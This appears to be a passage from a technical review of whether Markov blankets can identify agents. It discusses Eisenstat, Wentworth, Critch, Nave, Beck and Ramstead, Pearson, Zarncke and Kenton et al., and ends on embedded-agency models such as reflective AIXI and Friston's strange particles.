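A Markov blanket is a set of variables, so a modeller has to choose some variables before looking for a blanket. Two natural choices from physics are variables that describe places, such as what fills each tiny cube of water in a pond, and variables that describe particles, such as the position and speed of each molecule. If the variables describe places, a bacterium swims out of its blanket. If they describe particles, as in Friston's simulated soup, the blanket can travel with the bacterium, but the bacterium keeps replacing its molecules.

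### An animal on a grid

Sam Eisenstat, who works on agent foundations, came up with a simple argument against blankets made of places, and Demski published it in 2023. The argument uses a large grid of cells, with one variable for the contents of each cell at each second. An animal moves forward one row every second and also steps left or right, towards whichever side smells of food, with each side equally likely.

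No fixed set of these variables contains the whole animal and nothing else, because after 20 seconds the animal could be in any of 21 cells. A blanket certain to enclose it must enclose all 21, 20 of which hold air or perhaps another animal. A blanket around only the most likely cell, the middle one, misses the animal 82 per cent of the time.

Whether a set of variables is a Markov blanket depends on the variables' probabilities before we learn their values. Once we know every value, further information can't change those probabilities, so any set is trivially a blanket. We therefore can't find a moving animal's blanket by watching which way it goes.

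The argument applies to things whose movements depend on what they sense, which includes almost everything we would call an agent. It doesn't apply to a stone rolling along a known path, because we can list in advance the places the stone will pass through.

A fixed region of the grid may still have a path blanket. If influences travel only between neighbouring cells, the history of the region's edge can screen off its contents from everything else. But this blanket surrounds a patch of ground that the animal sometimes visits, rather than the animal itself.

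A modeller can avoid the problem by starting with variables such as "the animal's hunger" and "the animal's position". The animal's hunger is then a single variable wherever the animal goes. We described the heater and the animal looking for food this way, which is harmless if we already know what the agent is. But if we want to use the blanket to find where the agent is, choosing these variables already assumes the answer.

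### Variables that follow the skin

John Wentworth, another researcher in agent foundations, replied that Eisenstat's argument covers only blankets that consist of nodes in a given graph. A blanket can be any quantity that makes two parts of the world independent once we know it, including a complicated function of the whole world's state. One such function is the temperature of the animal's skin, wherever the skin is. Demski accepted this and withdrew the general claim, but kept the claim about blankets made of nodes in a causal graph.

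Wentworth also raised a difficulty for his own reply. If we don't know where the agent is, it seems we can't know which function to use. Demski replied that we can know that the temperature and lighting of the skin form a blanket without knowing where the skin is. Demski is right about location, but we still need to know what counts as skin.

On the grid, suppose the boundary is the smell reaching the animal and its latest step, the inside is its memory, and the outside includes its position. Suppose also that the animal has taken two steps and remembers the first. Its latest step alone leaves two possible positions, and its memory determines which is correct. So the boundary's present state does not screen the memory from the outside. The full record of steps does, because it determines the position. A blanket that moves with an animal therefore has to be a path blanket, at least if the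 animal remembers where it has been.

Allowing any function also makes blankets too easy to find. We could define the boundary variable as a complete copy of the outside. Once we know its value, we know everything about the outside, so learning the inside too adds no information about it. This trivial boundary meets the definition for any inside we choose.

The variables may also lose their causal meaning. We call something an input because changing it would change what happens inside. In the original grid, we know what it means to intervene on a variable, for example by heating a particular cell. Heating that cell warms the animal's skin only if the animal is there. "Skin temperature" doesn't correspond to any one cell, so the grid's causal arrows don't show what it influences or what influences it. Demski regards this as the main question the exchange left open, since an agent's boundary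 should let us talk about inputs and outputs.

One possible repair is to build a second, simpler causal model and match interventions in the grid to interventions in that model. Heating whichever cell holds the animal would count as warming the skin, and heating any other cell would count as changing the surroundings. The match is good if all the physical ways of warming the skin by a given amount have the same effects in the simpler model. This would rule out many contrived functions. We could then check a proposed boundary, but we would still need a way to find one.

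### Boundaries that leak

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch (2022) defines boundaries as approximate directed Markov blankets, which preserve the direction of influence. He splits the state of the world into the "viscera" (internal states), the environment (external states), and a boundary with a passive part (sensory states) and an active part (active states). *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* builds the same picture from two chains of events separated by a boundary. In one, a person's state influences that person's later states, and in the other, the environment's state influences its later states.

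Real boundaries leak, so Critch measures how much gets through. The measure is mutual information, the amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. With μ, a, s and η for the internal, active, sensory and external states, the leak inward over one step of time is

infiltration = I(next μ, next a ; η | μ, a, s).

This is how much the outside helps to predict the agent's next internal and active states for someone who already knows its present internal, active and sensory states. The leak outward, which Critch calls exfiltration, is

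exfiltration = I(next s, next η ; μ | s, a, η).

Critch combines the leaks at different times by taking an average or a maximum. If both are zero, the boundary is perfect.

Suppose a cell's chemistry is either on or off and normally copies the state of a receptor from one second earlier. The surroundings switch at random, so their current state can't be predicted from the receptor's. In one second out of ten, a molecule slips through the membrane and the chemistry copies the surroundings directly. Infiltration is then about 0.05 bits per second. It would be 1 bit per second if there were no membrane and the chemistry always copied the surroundings.

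This measure handles memory better than a steady-state blanket does. A squirrel's memory of a buried nut doesn't count as a leak, because the measure takes the squirrel's present internal state as known and counts only the further information that gets in. But the result depends on what happens to the system. If the surroundings in our example never changed, they would carry no information, and infiltration would be zero even without a membrane. A soap bubble and a tortoise may get the same score in a world where nothing ever hits them. To tell them apart, we need to know what would happen if something did, so we again have to consider interventions.

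Critch doesn't require the four parts to be separate regions of space, so they can follow an animal around, but together they must account for the whole world without counting anything twice. Garrabrant, commenting on the post, called the division of the boundary into active and passive parts unrealistic, because both sides or neither may control some features. Critch suggested giving each feature to whichever side controls it more. This would always classify the feature, but the classification wouldn't always be meaningful. For example, López-Díaz and Gershenson note that in the slime mould *Physarum*, the processes that register a disturbance also help to move the organism.

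The definition also requires the inside and boundary to together follow a decision rule, which predicts the next internal and active states from the present internal, active and sensory ones. The rule can't take the outside into account directly, so its predictions can be perfect only if infiltration is zero. If the rule keeps fitting over a long period, the boundary has stayed fairly intact and the system's own actions haven't destroyed it. Critch therefore describes a living system as one whose decisions keep it going as a decision-maker. He thinks this describes organisms better than minimising surprise does.

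This improves on conditional independence alone because it connects the boundary to what the system does. But Critch leaves open which rules count as decisions. A stone reliably follows the rule "stay as you are", and following it helps keep the stone intact. We need a restriction on the rules to exclude the stone, and Critch's measures of leakage don't supply one.

### Should we respect these boundaries?

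Critch wants to use boundaries to say how agents should treat each other, and in particular how AI systems should treat people. He proposes that respecting an agent means not crossing its boundary without its agreement. For example, when two single-celled paramecia exchange DNA, neither violates the other if both open their boundaries as a result of their own decision rules.

Critch speculates that groups of living systems tend to develop norms of this kind because information and causation mean the same thing to everyone, while preferences differ. He points out that in the United States, the principles of the Belmont Report already require scientific institutions to respect the autonomy of the people they experiment on.

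*Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* reports Demski's doubts about using Markov blankets to follow a moving agent, with the example of a grasshopper that may hop in either of two directions. A blanket drawn in space must either include some empty air or miss some of the grasshopper. A rule against crossing the blanket would then either forbid us to touch the air or fail to protect the grasshopper after it jumps. Demski didn't know of a better framework, but saw no fundamental reason why one couldn't exist. Three other alignment researchers told the post's author that they strongly disagreed with the criticism. The author removed it from a longer post after Demski changed his mind about the general claim.

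Even a blanket that follows the grasshopper perfectly wouldn't be enough to define respect. Someone can starve a person by locking them in a room, without anything crossing that person's skin. A surgeon who removes an appendix does cut through the skin, but with the patient's permission. Critch's account can explain both cases, but only by using the decision rule. Starvation ends the person's ability to decide anything, and the patient has decided to have the operation. So whether an act is respectful depends mostly on what we take the person's decisions to be, and much less on where the boundary lies.

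Boundaries also take time to form and to disappear. A reader of Critch's post asked when a baby that grows inside its mother comes to have its own boundary, and what happens to the boundary of someone who loses their agency over years before dying. It is not obvious how to answer either question using Critch's division of the world, because it uses the same possible internal and boundary states at every moment, including moments before the baby exists. We could add a state called "absent", but then someone would have to decide when a developing embryo stops being absent.

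### Bodies that don't keep their parts

Suppose a cell replaces 1 per cent of its membrane molecules every minute, chosen at random. After an hour, 55 per cent of the original molecules remain. After a day, fewer than one in a million do. A blanket made of the original molecules would by then be scattered through the surrounding water, although the cell would still have a membrane.

The philosopher Kathryn Nave argues in *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (2022) that organisms differ from machines because they continually destroy and rebuild their boundaries. She concludes that organisms do not have stable Markov blankets, and neither does any model that captures what organisms need to exist.

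Wentworth's reply can be extended to this case, because the thickness of the membrane or the number of open channels in it can stay well defined while its molecules are replaced. Turnover therefore rules out blankets made of a fixed set of particles, but not blankets made of properties that survive the replacement. Nave's stronger conclusion also requires a reason to think that no such properties last as long as the organism does.

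*From cognitivism to autopoiesis* (Allen and Friston, 2018) describes living as revisiting certain characteristic states over time. A person's body temperature fits this description, but growth and death don't. A child who has grown to 30 kilograms will never weigh 3 kilograms again, and a butterfly doesn't turn back into a caterpillar.

Death is even harder to fit into a steady state. Suppose an organism has a 1 per cent chance of dying each year, and death is permanent. Its chance of being alive after a century is 37 per cent, and this keeps falling. The only distribution that no longer changes gives death a probability of one. If the steady state literally described what the organism tends towards, the organism would tend towards being dead.

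Defenders can answer that the steady state describes an organism only over some limited period. That assumption is reasonable for body temperature over a week. For a growing child, though, we would need a new distribution every few months, and a theory of development should explain the changes between them. Chollat-Namy and Montévil, in *What Drives the Brain?*, raise the same worry about the brain. They ask whether minimising entropy is enough to account for open-ended changes in how a system is organised, and use the effects of psychedelic drugs as a difficult case.

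### Self-production first

Nave defines an organism by the fact that it makes itself, rather than by its parts or a steady state. Her doctoral thesis, *Every body's gotta eat* (2022), contrasts a living cell with the control centre of Britain's electricity grid. The control centre monitors millions of sensors and keeps the grid at 400 kilovolts, for example by having a power station in Wales release water from the top of a mountain when demand rises. It can also predict demand and act in advance, and it depends to some extent on its own success, since it needs electricity to run.

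But if the power fails and the backup generators run out, the centre's transistors and wires stay as they are, so it can carry on as before when the power returns. A cell's enzymes and membrane break down unless metabolism keeps repairing and replacing them, and metabolism can't happen without them. If the cell goes without energy for long enough, they break down and it can't restart when the energy returns.

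Nave's *A Drive to Survive* (2025) develops this into a book-length criticism of the free energy principle. On her reading, the principle reduces survival to maintaining the same most likely pattern of activity over time, which a control centre or even a pendulum can do without producing itself. She proposes closure of constraints instead, an idea she takes from the theoretical biologists Montévil, Moreno and Mossio. A constraint is a structure that channels a flow of matter or energy, as a membrane channels the flow of molecules. A set of constraints is closed if each one depends on others in the set to keep existing. For instance, enzymes help to make the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes from drifting apart.

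In Brain Inspired's *BI 242 Kathryn Nave* (2026), Nave adds that we can build a machine one part at a time, but the parts of an organism need each other from the start. She therefore thinks building an organism from scratch is almost impossible.

López-Díaz and Gershenson also treat self-production as basic and blankets as derived. They argue that explaining an organism's autonomy by its blanket presupposes the organisation that made and repaired the boundary. In their view, a biologist should first identify which processes maintain each other, and may then use a blanket to summarise the statistical dependencies between them. An organism described this way would have many overlapping blankets, one for each process or loop of processes. A blanket would be biologically meaningful only if it matched structures that measure or control something and help keep the whole system going.

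Supporters and critics of the free energy principle agree that cells rebuild their membranes. *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation*, which supports the principle, says that life has evolved ways to generate, maintain and repair its blankets. The two sides disagree about whether conditional independence explains anything about the rebuilding. The critics have the better argument, because a boundary that an engineer installed satisfies the definition of a blanket just as well as one that the system repairs.

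However, self-production may be a better test for life than for agency. The office robot keeps track of its beliefs and chooses its actions, but it doesn't make its own wheels. Nave would say that it has no purposes of its own. López-Díaz and Gershenson similarly say that a trained language model by itself lacks biological autonomy because it doesn't maintain its hardware or energy supply. Someone trying to predict the robot's next action can accept this and still find it useful to treat the robot as an agent.

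Closure doesn't always give a definite boundary either. A beaver's dam channels water, the beaver repairs the dam, and the pond behind it protects the beaver. If this mutual dependence is enough for membership, the dam is part of the beaver. We could require stronger or faster dependence, but then we have to specify a threshold.

### Letting the labels change

A defender of Markov blankets can try to accommodate organisms that move, grow and die by making two changes. The first is to use path blankets, which don't need a steady state and so can apply to a history that begins with an egg and ends with a dead butterfly. The second is to let the labels "internal", "boundary" and "external" move between variables over time, as Beck and Ramstead's algorithm does. When the animal on the grid steps left, the cell it enters becomes internal and the cell it leaves becomes external. When it eats a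 berry, the berry's molecules change labels too.

This answers Eisenstat's original objection, because the set of enclosed variables is no longer fixed. But the proof that a path blanket follows from missing influences relies on each variable keeping its label. If labels can change, the proof needs two more conditions.

Matter has to enter through the boundary. Otherwise a molecule could bring its own state into the cell without leaving a trace in the boundary's history. Eating usually meets this condition, since food passes through the mouth and the lining of the gut.

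A change of label also mustn't depend directly on both the inside and the outside. Suppose a molecule enters a cell if either the pressure outside is high or the pressure inside is low. Its entry is then a collider, like the bell in the two-coin example, so knowing whether it entered makes the inside and the outside statistically dependent. Real membranes often work like this, because the concentrations on both sides affect how molecules move through them. We can restore the screening by counting a thin layer on each side as part of the boundary, if those layers alone determine what crosses.

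Labels that change over time can represent an organism that gains or loses parts, but the list of variables being labelled must stay fixed. López-Díaz and Gershenson distinguish three ways a model of an organism might have to change. The probabilities may change while the variables and their connections stay the same, as when a squirrel learns where to find nuts. The connections may change, as when a damaged nerve grows back along a new route. Or the variables themselves may change, as when a tadpole grows legs and can do things that no earlier description of it included. Standard methods can represent the first two kinds of change, but López-Díaz and Gershenson say they don't yet have a complete mathematics for the third.

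The tadpole and the frog both consist of molecules, so one list of molecular variables can cover them both, but the list doesn't specify which molecules make up a leg. To identify legs, or a boundary that stays with the animal as it grows them, we need a rule for labeling the molecules. If a biologist writes the rule, it will contain the biologist's idea of what a frog is. The alternative is to learn the rule from recordings of how the molecules move.

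## Do boundaries found in data match the agents we recognise?

Beck and Ramstead designed their algorithm to work out, from recordings alone, which small parts of a system form an object. Every part of a system has a Markov blanket at every moment, so there are far too many candidates to check one by one. They therefore add a requirement, which doesn't come from the free energy principle, that the best boundary must give the simplest description of how the whole system changes.

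### Learning the labels

Suppose we have measurements of many small elements over time, such as the temperature at each point along a fuse. The algorithm summarises them with three small groups of large-scale variables, one each for the inside, the boundary and the environment. Every element has one label at a time, and its measurements depend only on the group that matches its label. Starting from an initial guess, the algorithm repeats three steps:

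1. It estimates the label of each element at each moment from the current values of the large-scale variables.
2. It uses these labels to re-estimate the large-scale variables.
3. It refits the laws that say how the large-scale variables change, how often labels change, and how the measurements depend on both.

Under the model's laws, the inside and environment variables can't influence each other directly. An element labelled "inside" must also become part of the boundary before it can be labelled "environment". In the general model, only the boundary variables affect how labels change, so a change of label can't become a collider between the inside and the environment. Beck and Ramstead tested a simpler version, in which the large-scale laws are linear and labels change with fixed probabilities. This version also allows each label to cover several "roles", so burnt and unburnt fuse can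 both count as environment even though they look different.

The algorithm scores each solution by its negative variational free energy, which is a lower bound on the log-probability of the data. Unnecessary variables and roles therefore lower the score. This free energy is that of the scientist's model of the system. Beck and Ramstead contrast their approach with the usual claim that *things* minimise surprise. For them, it is worth calling something an object if doing so makes the scientist's observations less surprising.

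### From Newton's cradle to a simulated cell

Newton's cradle is a row of hanging balls. When a ball at one end swings into the row, the ball at the other end swings out. Beck and Ramstead simulated a cradle of five balls and released up to three of them from the side. An older method, which keeps labels fixed, always centred the object on the middle ball. Their new algorithm most often labelled the moving balls as the object and the still ones as the environment. It labelled balls as boundary only during a collision, so most of the time no ball had that label. In the second most common solution, the still balls were the boundary, with the object swinging on one side and the environment on the other.

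The fuse was a harder test, because the flame keeps moving to new material. Friston had written in 2013 that a candle flame has no blanket. The algorithm received 200 recordings of fuel, oxidiser and temperature, and labelled the burning zone as the object, its front and back as the boundary, and the rest of the fuse as the environment. In one recording the flame went out, and the object disappeared with it. These results are a good answer to the claim that nothing with changing parts can have a blanket. However, the inside variable mostly tracked how much heat the flame released, and the environment variable was the best record of the flame's position.

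The data for the Lorenz system was only the position of one moving point, which circles one region for a while and then switches to another. The algorithm labelled the point "object" in the left region, "environment" in the right and "boundary" in between. This is a reasonable way to divide up the motion, but the labels mark phases of one point's motion rather than an object enclosed by a boundary.

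Finally, Beck and Ramstead simulated particles that gather into something like a cell, with a nucleus and a membrane. They allowed for up to 11 objects, and the algorithm used five: a disordered early state, a simple membrane, a more complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. It did not pick out the cell as a single object. When the membrane changed shape, the algorithm treated it as a different object, although we would probably say the same membrane had developed. Eight particles near the nucleus kept switching labels.

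The cell result is awkward if we want to find agents, because the most natural candidate is the whole cell. López-Díaz and Gershenson expect an organism to contain nested and partly overlapping blankets, for example around its metabolism and its sensing. They build on a proposal by Kiverstein and colleagues, in which one component's activity maintains the conditions that another needs to keep going. Beck and Ramstead's algorithm can't represent this nesting because it gives each particle only one label at a time, so a particle can't belong to both the nucleus and the cell.

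Beck and Ramstead judged success partly by whether the labels agreed with human intuition. They say people see Newton's cradle either as a pendulum or as two interacting sets of balls, and that the two common solutions match these views. They ran each example at least ten times and reported the run with the highest score. On the fuse, some runs gave less sensible answers, such as treating the burnt section as the object, but those runs scored lower. This is encouraging because the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what a flame is. The other examples are less convincing, since almost any tidy division of the Lorenz system would look reasonable.

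Prediction would be a better test, and Beck and Ramstead think it is the purpose of labels. But they say the current version of their algorithm can't be relied on for prediction. It treats any nonlinear behaviour as noise, and without new data its labels soon drift towards fixed average probabilities. So we know the algorithm can produce sensible labels for a recording it has already processed, but not that those labels help predict what the system will do next.

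### Do chemical spots have blankets?

Pearson started with objects that are easy to see and asked whether their edges are Markov blankets. The objects are spots in a simulation of two chemicals, a substrate and an activator that uses up the substrate to make more of itself. Spots of activator grow, stretch and divide, and when crowded they compete for substrate and some die. They form through short-range interactions, which should produce Markov blankets according to Friston's original argument.

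Pearson measured the average activator concentration in the core of each spot and in a ring just outside it. The proposed blanket was the flux, meaning the net flow of each chemical across the spot's edge. To test it, Pearson used conditional mutual information, which is the average value of

ln [P(x, y | z) / (P(x | z) × P(y | z))],

where x is the inside, y is the outside and z is the boundary. It is zero only if inside and outside are conditionally independent given the boundary. Unlike a correlation, it also detects relationships that don't follow a straight line. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the result of a fair coin toss carries 0.69 nats. In the earlier example with two coins and a bell, the coins share no information by themselves, but they share 0.13 nats given whether the bell rang.

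Across about 96,000 records of spots, the inside and outside of a spot shared 0.075 nats of mutual information. This rose to 0.130 nats given the flux, the proposed boundary, so knowing the boundary made the inside more informative about the outside. It fell to 0.061 nats given the concentrations at the edge of the spot, a reduction of only about a fifth.

Conditioning on flux raises the dependence between inside and outside because flux is a collider, a variable that both sides affect. Chemicals diffuse from high concentrations to low ones, so the flow depends on the difference between the two sides. Suppose the flow equals the concentration inside minus the concentration outside, and we know that it is 2. If we then learn that the inside is at 5, the outside must be at 3, even if the two concentrations were originally unrelated. The concentration at the edge is a more natural candidate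 for a blanket because one side can affect the other through it. Pearson kept flux as the main test because switching to whichever variable gave the best result would make it too easy to find a blanket.

A simpler test using Pearson correlations seemed more favourable to flux. Accounting for flux removed 38 to 40 per cent of the variance that inside and outside shared, though most of the linear dependence remained. The test also misses any dependence that isn't linear, and it combined the two flows into one number. Accounting for both flows separately left a stronger correlation.

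The results might depend on how Pearson drew the edges of the spots. A different method gave a linear dependence only about a third as large. In the more general test, however, conditioning on flux still raised the dependence, from 0.086 to 0.148 nats.

### A thicker boundary

Pearson then added a band of the surrounding chemicals to the boundary and measured how much information the core contained about the region beyond this wider boundary. For comparison, Pearson repeated the measurement in places without a spot, using discs the same size as the spots (a radius of about 21 pixels).

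| Remaining dependence (nats) | No band, flux only | 8-pixel band | 16-pixel band | 24-pixel band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 |
| Empty discs | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 |

The true values can't be negative, so those below zero are estimation errors. A band about as thick as a spot's radius screens the core from what lies beyond the band. But it also screens empty discs, and a thinner band is enough for them. We should expect this screening wherever chemicals spread by diffusion, and it doesn't distinguish a spot from the space between spots.

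These measurements use one average for the inside and another for the outside. Averaging within each region can't increase the information the two regions share, so if the averages are dependent given the flux, the full inside and outside must be at least as dependent. This strengthens the negative result, provided that the way Pearson drew the regions didn't create the dependence. The positive result is weaker because the averages can be independent while finer details of the inside and outside are still linked, so the thick band may not be a blanket for everything in the spot.

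Summarising the *boundary* offers no such guarantee. Pearson reduced the whole edge to two numbers, and the concentration at every point along it might screen the inside from the outside much better. Pearson also looked only at single moments, so the experiment doesn't test path blankets. It does show that a thin edge around a lifelike object isn't always a steady-state blanket in the variables we measure there.

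### Steady states and free energy

Friston's theory concerns a steady state, and Pearson could not prove that the simulation had reached one. Pearson therefore ran copies that began with tiny random differences. After 3,000 steps, the numbers of spots in different copies were still correlated (0.46), and the correlation disappeared only by about step 4,800. Repeating the linear test after 5,000 steps gave almost the same result as before, so the flux blanket probably didn't fail because the simulation was stopped too early. However, Friston's theory also assumes continuous noise, and the simulation has none after the start.

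Pearson also calculated a variational free energy for each spot, treating the outside as the hidden state, the flux as the observation and the core as encoding a belief. Averaged over 689 divisions, the free energy rose as a spot approached division and fell afterwards. It was almost entirely the surprisal of the flux, so it mainly measured how unusual the flux was. A much simpler measure that does not involve beliefs, the difference between a spot's profile and an average spot's, followed nearly the same course (a correlation of 0.93).

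The spots follow two chemical equations in which no belief appears, and a scientist can compute free energy whether or not anything is making inferences. So finding that free energy behaves sensibly in a real organism doesn't show that the organism is making inferences. Better evidence would be behaviour that a model of beliefs predicts and simpler descriptions don't.

### Grouping variables into agents

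Zarncke, in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, tries to find agents in recordings without being told what any of the variables mean. Part of the motivation is that powerful AI agents may not have an obvious body, since one might run across several computers. The program first removes variables that hardly change. It then sorts the rest into clusters that share a lot of mutual information, and tests each cluster for a blanket by checking whether

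P(next I, next E | I, S, A) = P(next I | I, S, A) × P(next E | I, S, A),

where I, E, S and A are the internal, external, sensory and active variables. Since real boundaries leak, the program accepts a small amount of remaining dependence. If the clusters still fail, it tries again with fewer of them.

Zarncke tested the program on simulated agents that follow simple rules in a shared environment. It found some of them, but it quickly merged agents that shared resources or otherwise interacted. Interaction creates dependence that the test counts as a leak, and when the test fails, the program makes fewer, larger clusters. A higher tolerance for leaks would keep more agents separate, but the program would also accept boundaries that do little to screen the inside from the outside. Zarncke suggests that the boundary of a real agent is where it can have an effective policy connecting inputs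 to outputs, even if that boundary isn't especially tight.

Devices that do the same thing also merge into a single agent, even if they are far apart, as with several solar panels that respond identically to the sun. Suppose the sun is out half the time, every panel's sensor registers it perfectly, and one time in ten each panel's motor does the opposite of what it should. Two sensors on different panels then share 1 bit of information, while a sensor and its own motor share only 0.53 bits. A program that groups the most closely related variables first will join the two sensors before it joins either sensor to its motor.

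Zarncke came to think this result made sense, since nothing in the recorded data separates the panels. But they are separate devices, because if we shaded one, only that one would respond. They happen to have been exposed to identical conditions, and a program that only observes them can't distinguish them from one device with several parts.

The program also misclassifies variables that rarely change, and Zarncke rewrote the simulated agents to avoid rare changes. This is a serious weakness for finding agents in nature, where an animal's most important decisions may be rare. A hidden common cause can also cause errors, and Zarncke says the program can't yet discover agents in real-world data.

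### Changing what actions do

As Zarncke remarks, people often check whether something is an agent by prodding it to see if it evades them. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents in terms of intervention, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

They illustrate this with a mouse between two squares on an icy floor. The mouse moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

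0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 if it tries to go left. Now suppose we make the floor so slippery that the mouse ends up on the opposite side three times in four. It should start aiming left. If it does so after enough trials to learn about the change, this is evidence that it was choosing its direction in order to reach the cheese.

The full method separates ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, from the mechanisms that govern them, such as the slipperiness of the floor and the mouse's decision rule. An experimenter changes one mechanism and checks whether a second responds while the rest are held fixed. Further experiments separate goals from means. If the cheese is made equally easy to get from either square, a mouse that only wants cheese will stop responding to how slippery the floor is, which shows that its position was only a means. If the floor moves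 the mouse at random whatever it chooses, its choices should stop responding to where the cheese is. If they still respond, something else is driving them, such as a reflex triggered by the smell.

This test correctly excludes objects that are useful by accident. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. The test also excludes our coin counter, which doesn't adjust its bets when the odds change.

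It also excludes thermostats, which is less obvious. If someone replaced a heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat would keep switching it on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with* its design process as an agent. They say the same about most policies learned by reinforcement learning, which stop adapting once training ends. By this reasoning, an insect with a fixed routine would be an agent only together with natural selection. Biehl and Virgo point out that an algorithm based on their own definition would examine only the machine, not how it was made. The better approach depends on what we want to know. We can predict what a thermostat will do tonight without considering its designers, but explaining why it switches the heater on when the room is cold requires including them.

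Kenton and colleagues prove that their method recovers the correct decisions and goals, assuming that agents choose optimally in every situation and that the experimenter can change each mechanism at will. Experiments on real animals rarely meet either condition. The paper applies the method only to worked examples, so it doesn't show how well the method works on a real mouse that is slow to learn or isn't hungry.

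Even under ideal conditions, the method can merge agents or miss them. It groups decisions by the goals they serve, so a person and a robot that helps them towards the same goal count as one agent. It can also miss an agent that gets what it wants only through other agents' reactions to its policy. Suppose a parent wants a child's room to be tidy and gives the child a sticker afterwards if it is. The parent's rule affects whether the child tidies, but the method counts only goals that come after the decision itself. The parent decides whether to give the sticker after the tidying has happened, so the method wouldn't identify the parent as an agent.

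### Boundaries, agents and the choice of variables

Boundaries are too common to identify agents. *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets*, a post on LessWrong, gives the example of a rock, which isn't an agent but has a fairly clear boundary that usually outlasts those of living things. A commenter disputed that the rock's boundary is robust, since a hammer blow destroys a rock, while an injured person survives by acting on the world. This distinction is sensible but concerns how something responds to damage, which is closer to Flint's definition of an optimising system than to conditional independence. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) adapts Beck and Ramstead's algorithm to product design, where a cup's blanket is its wall, rim and handle.

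A strict boundary test also misses agents we would want to include. Two people in conversation exchange information constantly, so a program like Zarncke's could easily treat them as one agent. A more tolerant program might separate them, but someone has to set the tolerance, and the obvious way is to adjust it until the program finds the two people we already know are there.

The results depend just as much on the choice of variables. In Pearson's experiment, the same edge increases the dependence between inside and outside when described by flux, but reduces that dependence when described by concentrations. Beck and Ramstead choose which measurements to record, how many objects to allow and how many large-scale variables each object may have.

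Intervening doesn't remove this problem. Kenton and colleagues describe a designer whose blueprint leads to a thermometer, which then gives correct or incorrect readings. If the model includes all three stages, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if we leave out the blueprint, or the goal if we leave out the readings instead. Each description is reasonable, since someone did decide to make a thermometer and someone did want one. But what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which other variables are in the model, and Kenton and colleagues offer advice on choosing variables rather than a procedure.

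The two approaches could be combined by using a boundary algorithm to propose candidates and then intervening to see which ones adapt. This would rule out the rock and the cup, but it would be hard to carry out because Kenton and colleagues require a clear way to measure and change every variable, and a learned boundary doesn't provide one. In the simulated cell, we can push any particle. But to test whether the cell is an agent, we would have to change the effects of its actions, and we can't tell from the labels "inside" and "boundary" which movements of the membrane are actions.

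## Which problems of embedded agency do these frameworks address?

Demski and Garrabrant described four problems for Emmy, an agent who lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has to model a world larger than herself, choose actions, trust her successors and keep her own parts working together. An observer can find Emmy's boundary, settle what her states mean and describe her accurately without helping her with any of these problems.

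### Modelling a world that contains the agent

Active inference suits an agent that is smaller than its world because the agent can manage with approximate beliefs. But the agent still needs a generative model to start from, and *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* calls choosing the right one an open problem.

The coin counter can become practically certain of a false hypothesis even when every update is correct and its free energy is as low as its model allows. Suppose it is deciding between its two biased coins, which land heads 75 and 25 per cent of the time, but the coin is actually fair. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which is enough to make the counter practically certain that it has one of the biased coins. If the tosses go on long enough, the difference will change sign and the counter will become just as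 certain of the other.

*Possible Principles* proposes that agents should also learn the structure of their models, by comparing the accuracy and complexity of candidate models. If 100 tosses produce 50 heads, the sequence is about 1.8 million times as probable under a fair coin as under either biased coin, so an agent that considered a fair coin would soon prefer it. The paper's main practical example is AXIOM, an agent that builds models out of objects and masters arcade games within 10,000 steps of play. This is progress on learning a model, but the agent can only find structures that can be expressed in the language its designers chose for candidate models.

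In Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can leave part of the world unspecified. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the plan with the best worst case across the set. In the world that echoes each action back, such an agent could use the hypothesis "every signal repeats my last action" without having to predict its own actions. It can therefore rely on something true about its world without modelling the rest. The drawback is that the agent plans as if everything its hypothesis leaves unspecified will go badly.

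Emmy's model also has to include Emmy. AIXI can't do this, because AIXI is not among its own hypotheses. One repair uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that programs can query about the behaviour of other programs, including those that use the same device. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, and then does the opposite of the answer. Any definite answer would be wrong. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random when the probability is exactly one half, so the program outputs 1 half the time.

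With a reflective oracle, an agent like AIXI can include agents like itself among its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter call this version, reflective AIXI, an "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated) approach to embeddedness". No program can implement the oracle exactly, but a program can approximate it more closely the longer it runs.

Self-AIXI goes further and predicts its own future behaviour. It keeps one set of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy. It plans only one step ahead, estimating for each action the reward that would follow if it then behaved as its self-model predicts. The guarantee that it behaves well requires an optimal policy to be among its hypotheses about itself. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), by Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, uses reflective oracles to meet this requirement.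 *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) presents Self-AIXI as a way to approximate AIXI without searching every sequence of actions, but still assumes that the true environment is in the model class.

The embedded versions of AIXI therefore handle self-reference well, but only by ignoring limits on computation. Active inference works within those limits but doesn't guarantee that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses. Emmy needs to handle self-reference with limited computation, and neither approach makes that possible.

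### Strange particles

Friston and his collaborators identify a type of system that appears to have beliefs about its own actions. They call anything with a Markov blanket a particle. Friston and colleagues define a strange particle as a conservative (noise-free) particle whose active states do not directly influence its internal states:

dμ/dt = f(s, μ),

where μ stands for the internal states and s for the sensory states. The inside is affected by its own actions only through the senses, much as a person may feel or see where their arm has gone. If each sensory history leads to a different internal history, we can read the internal history as a belief about two hidden things, the external states η and the actions a:

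q(η, a) = p(η, a | s).

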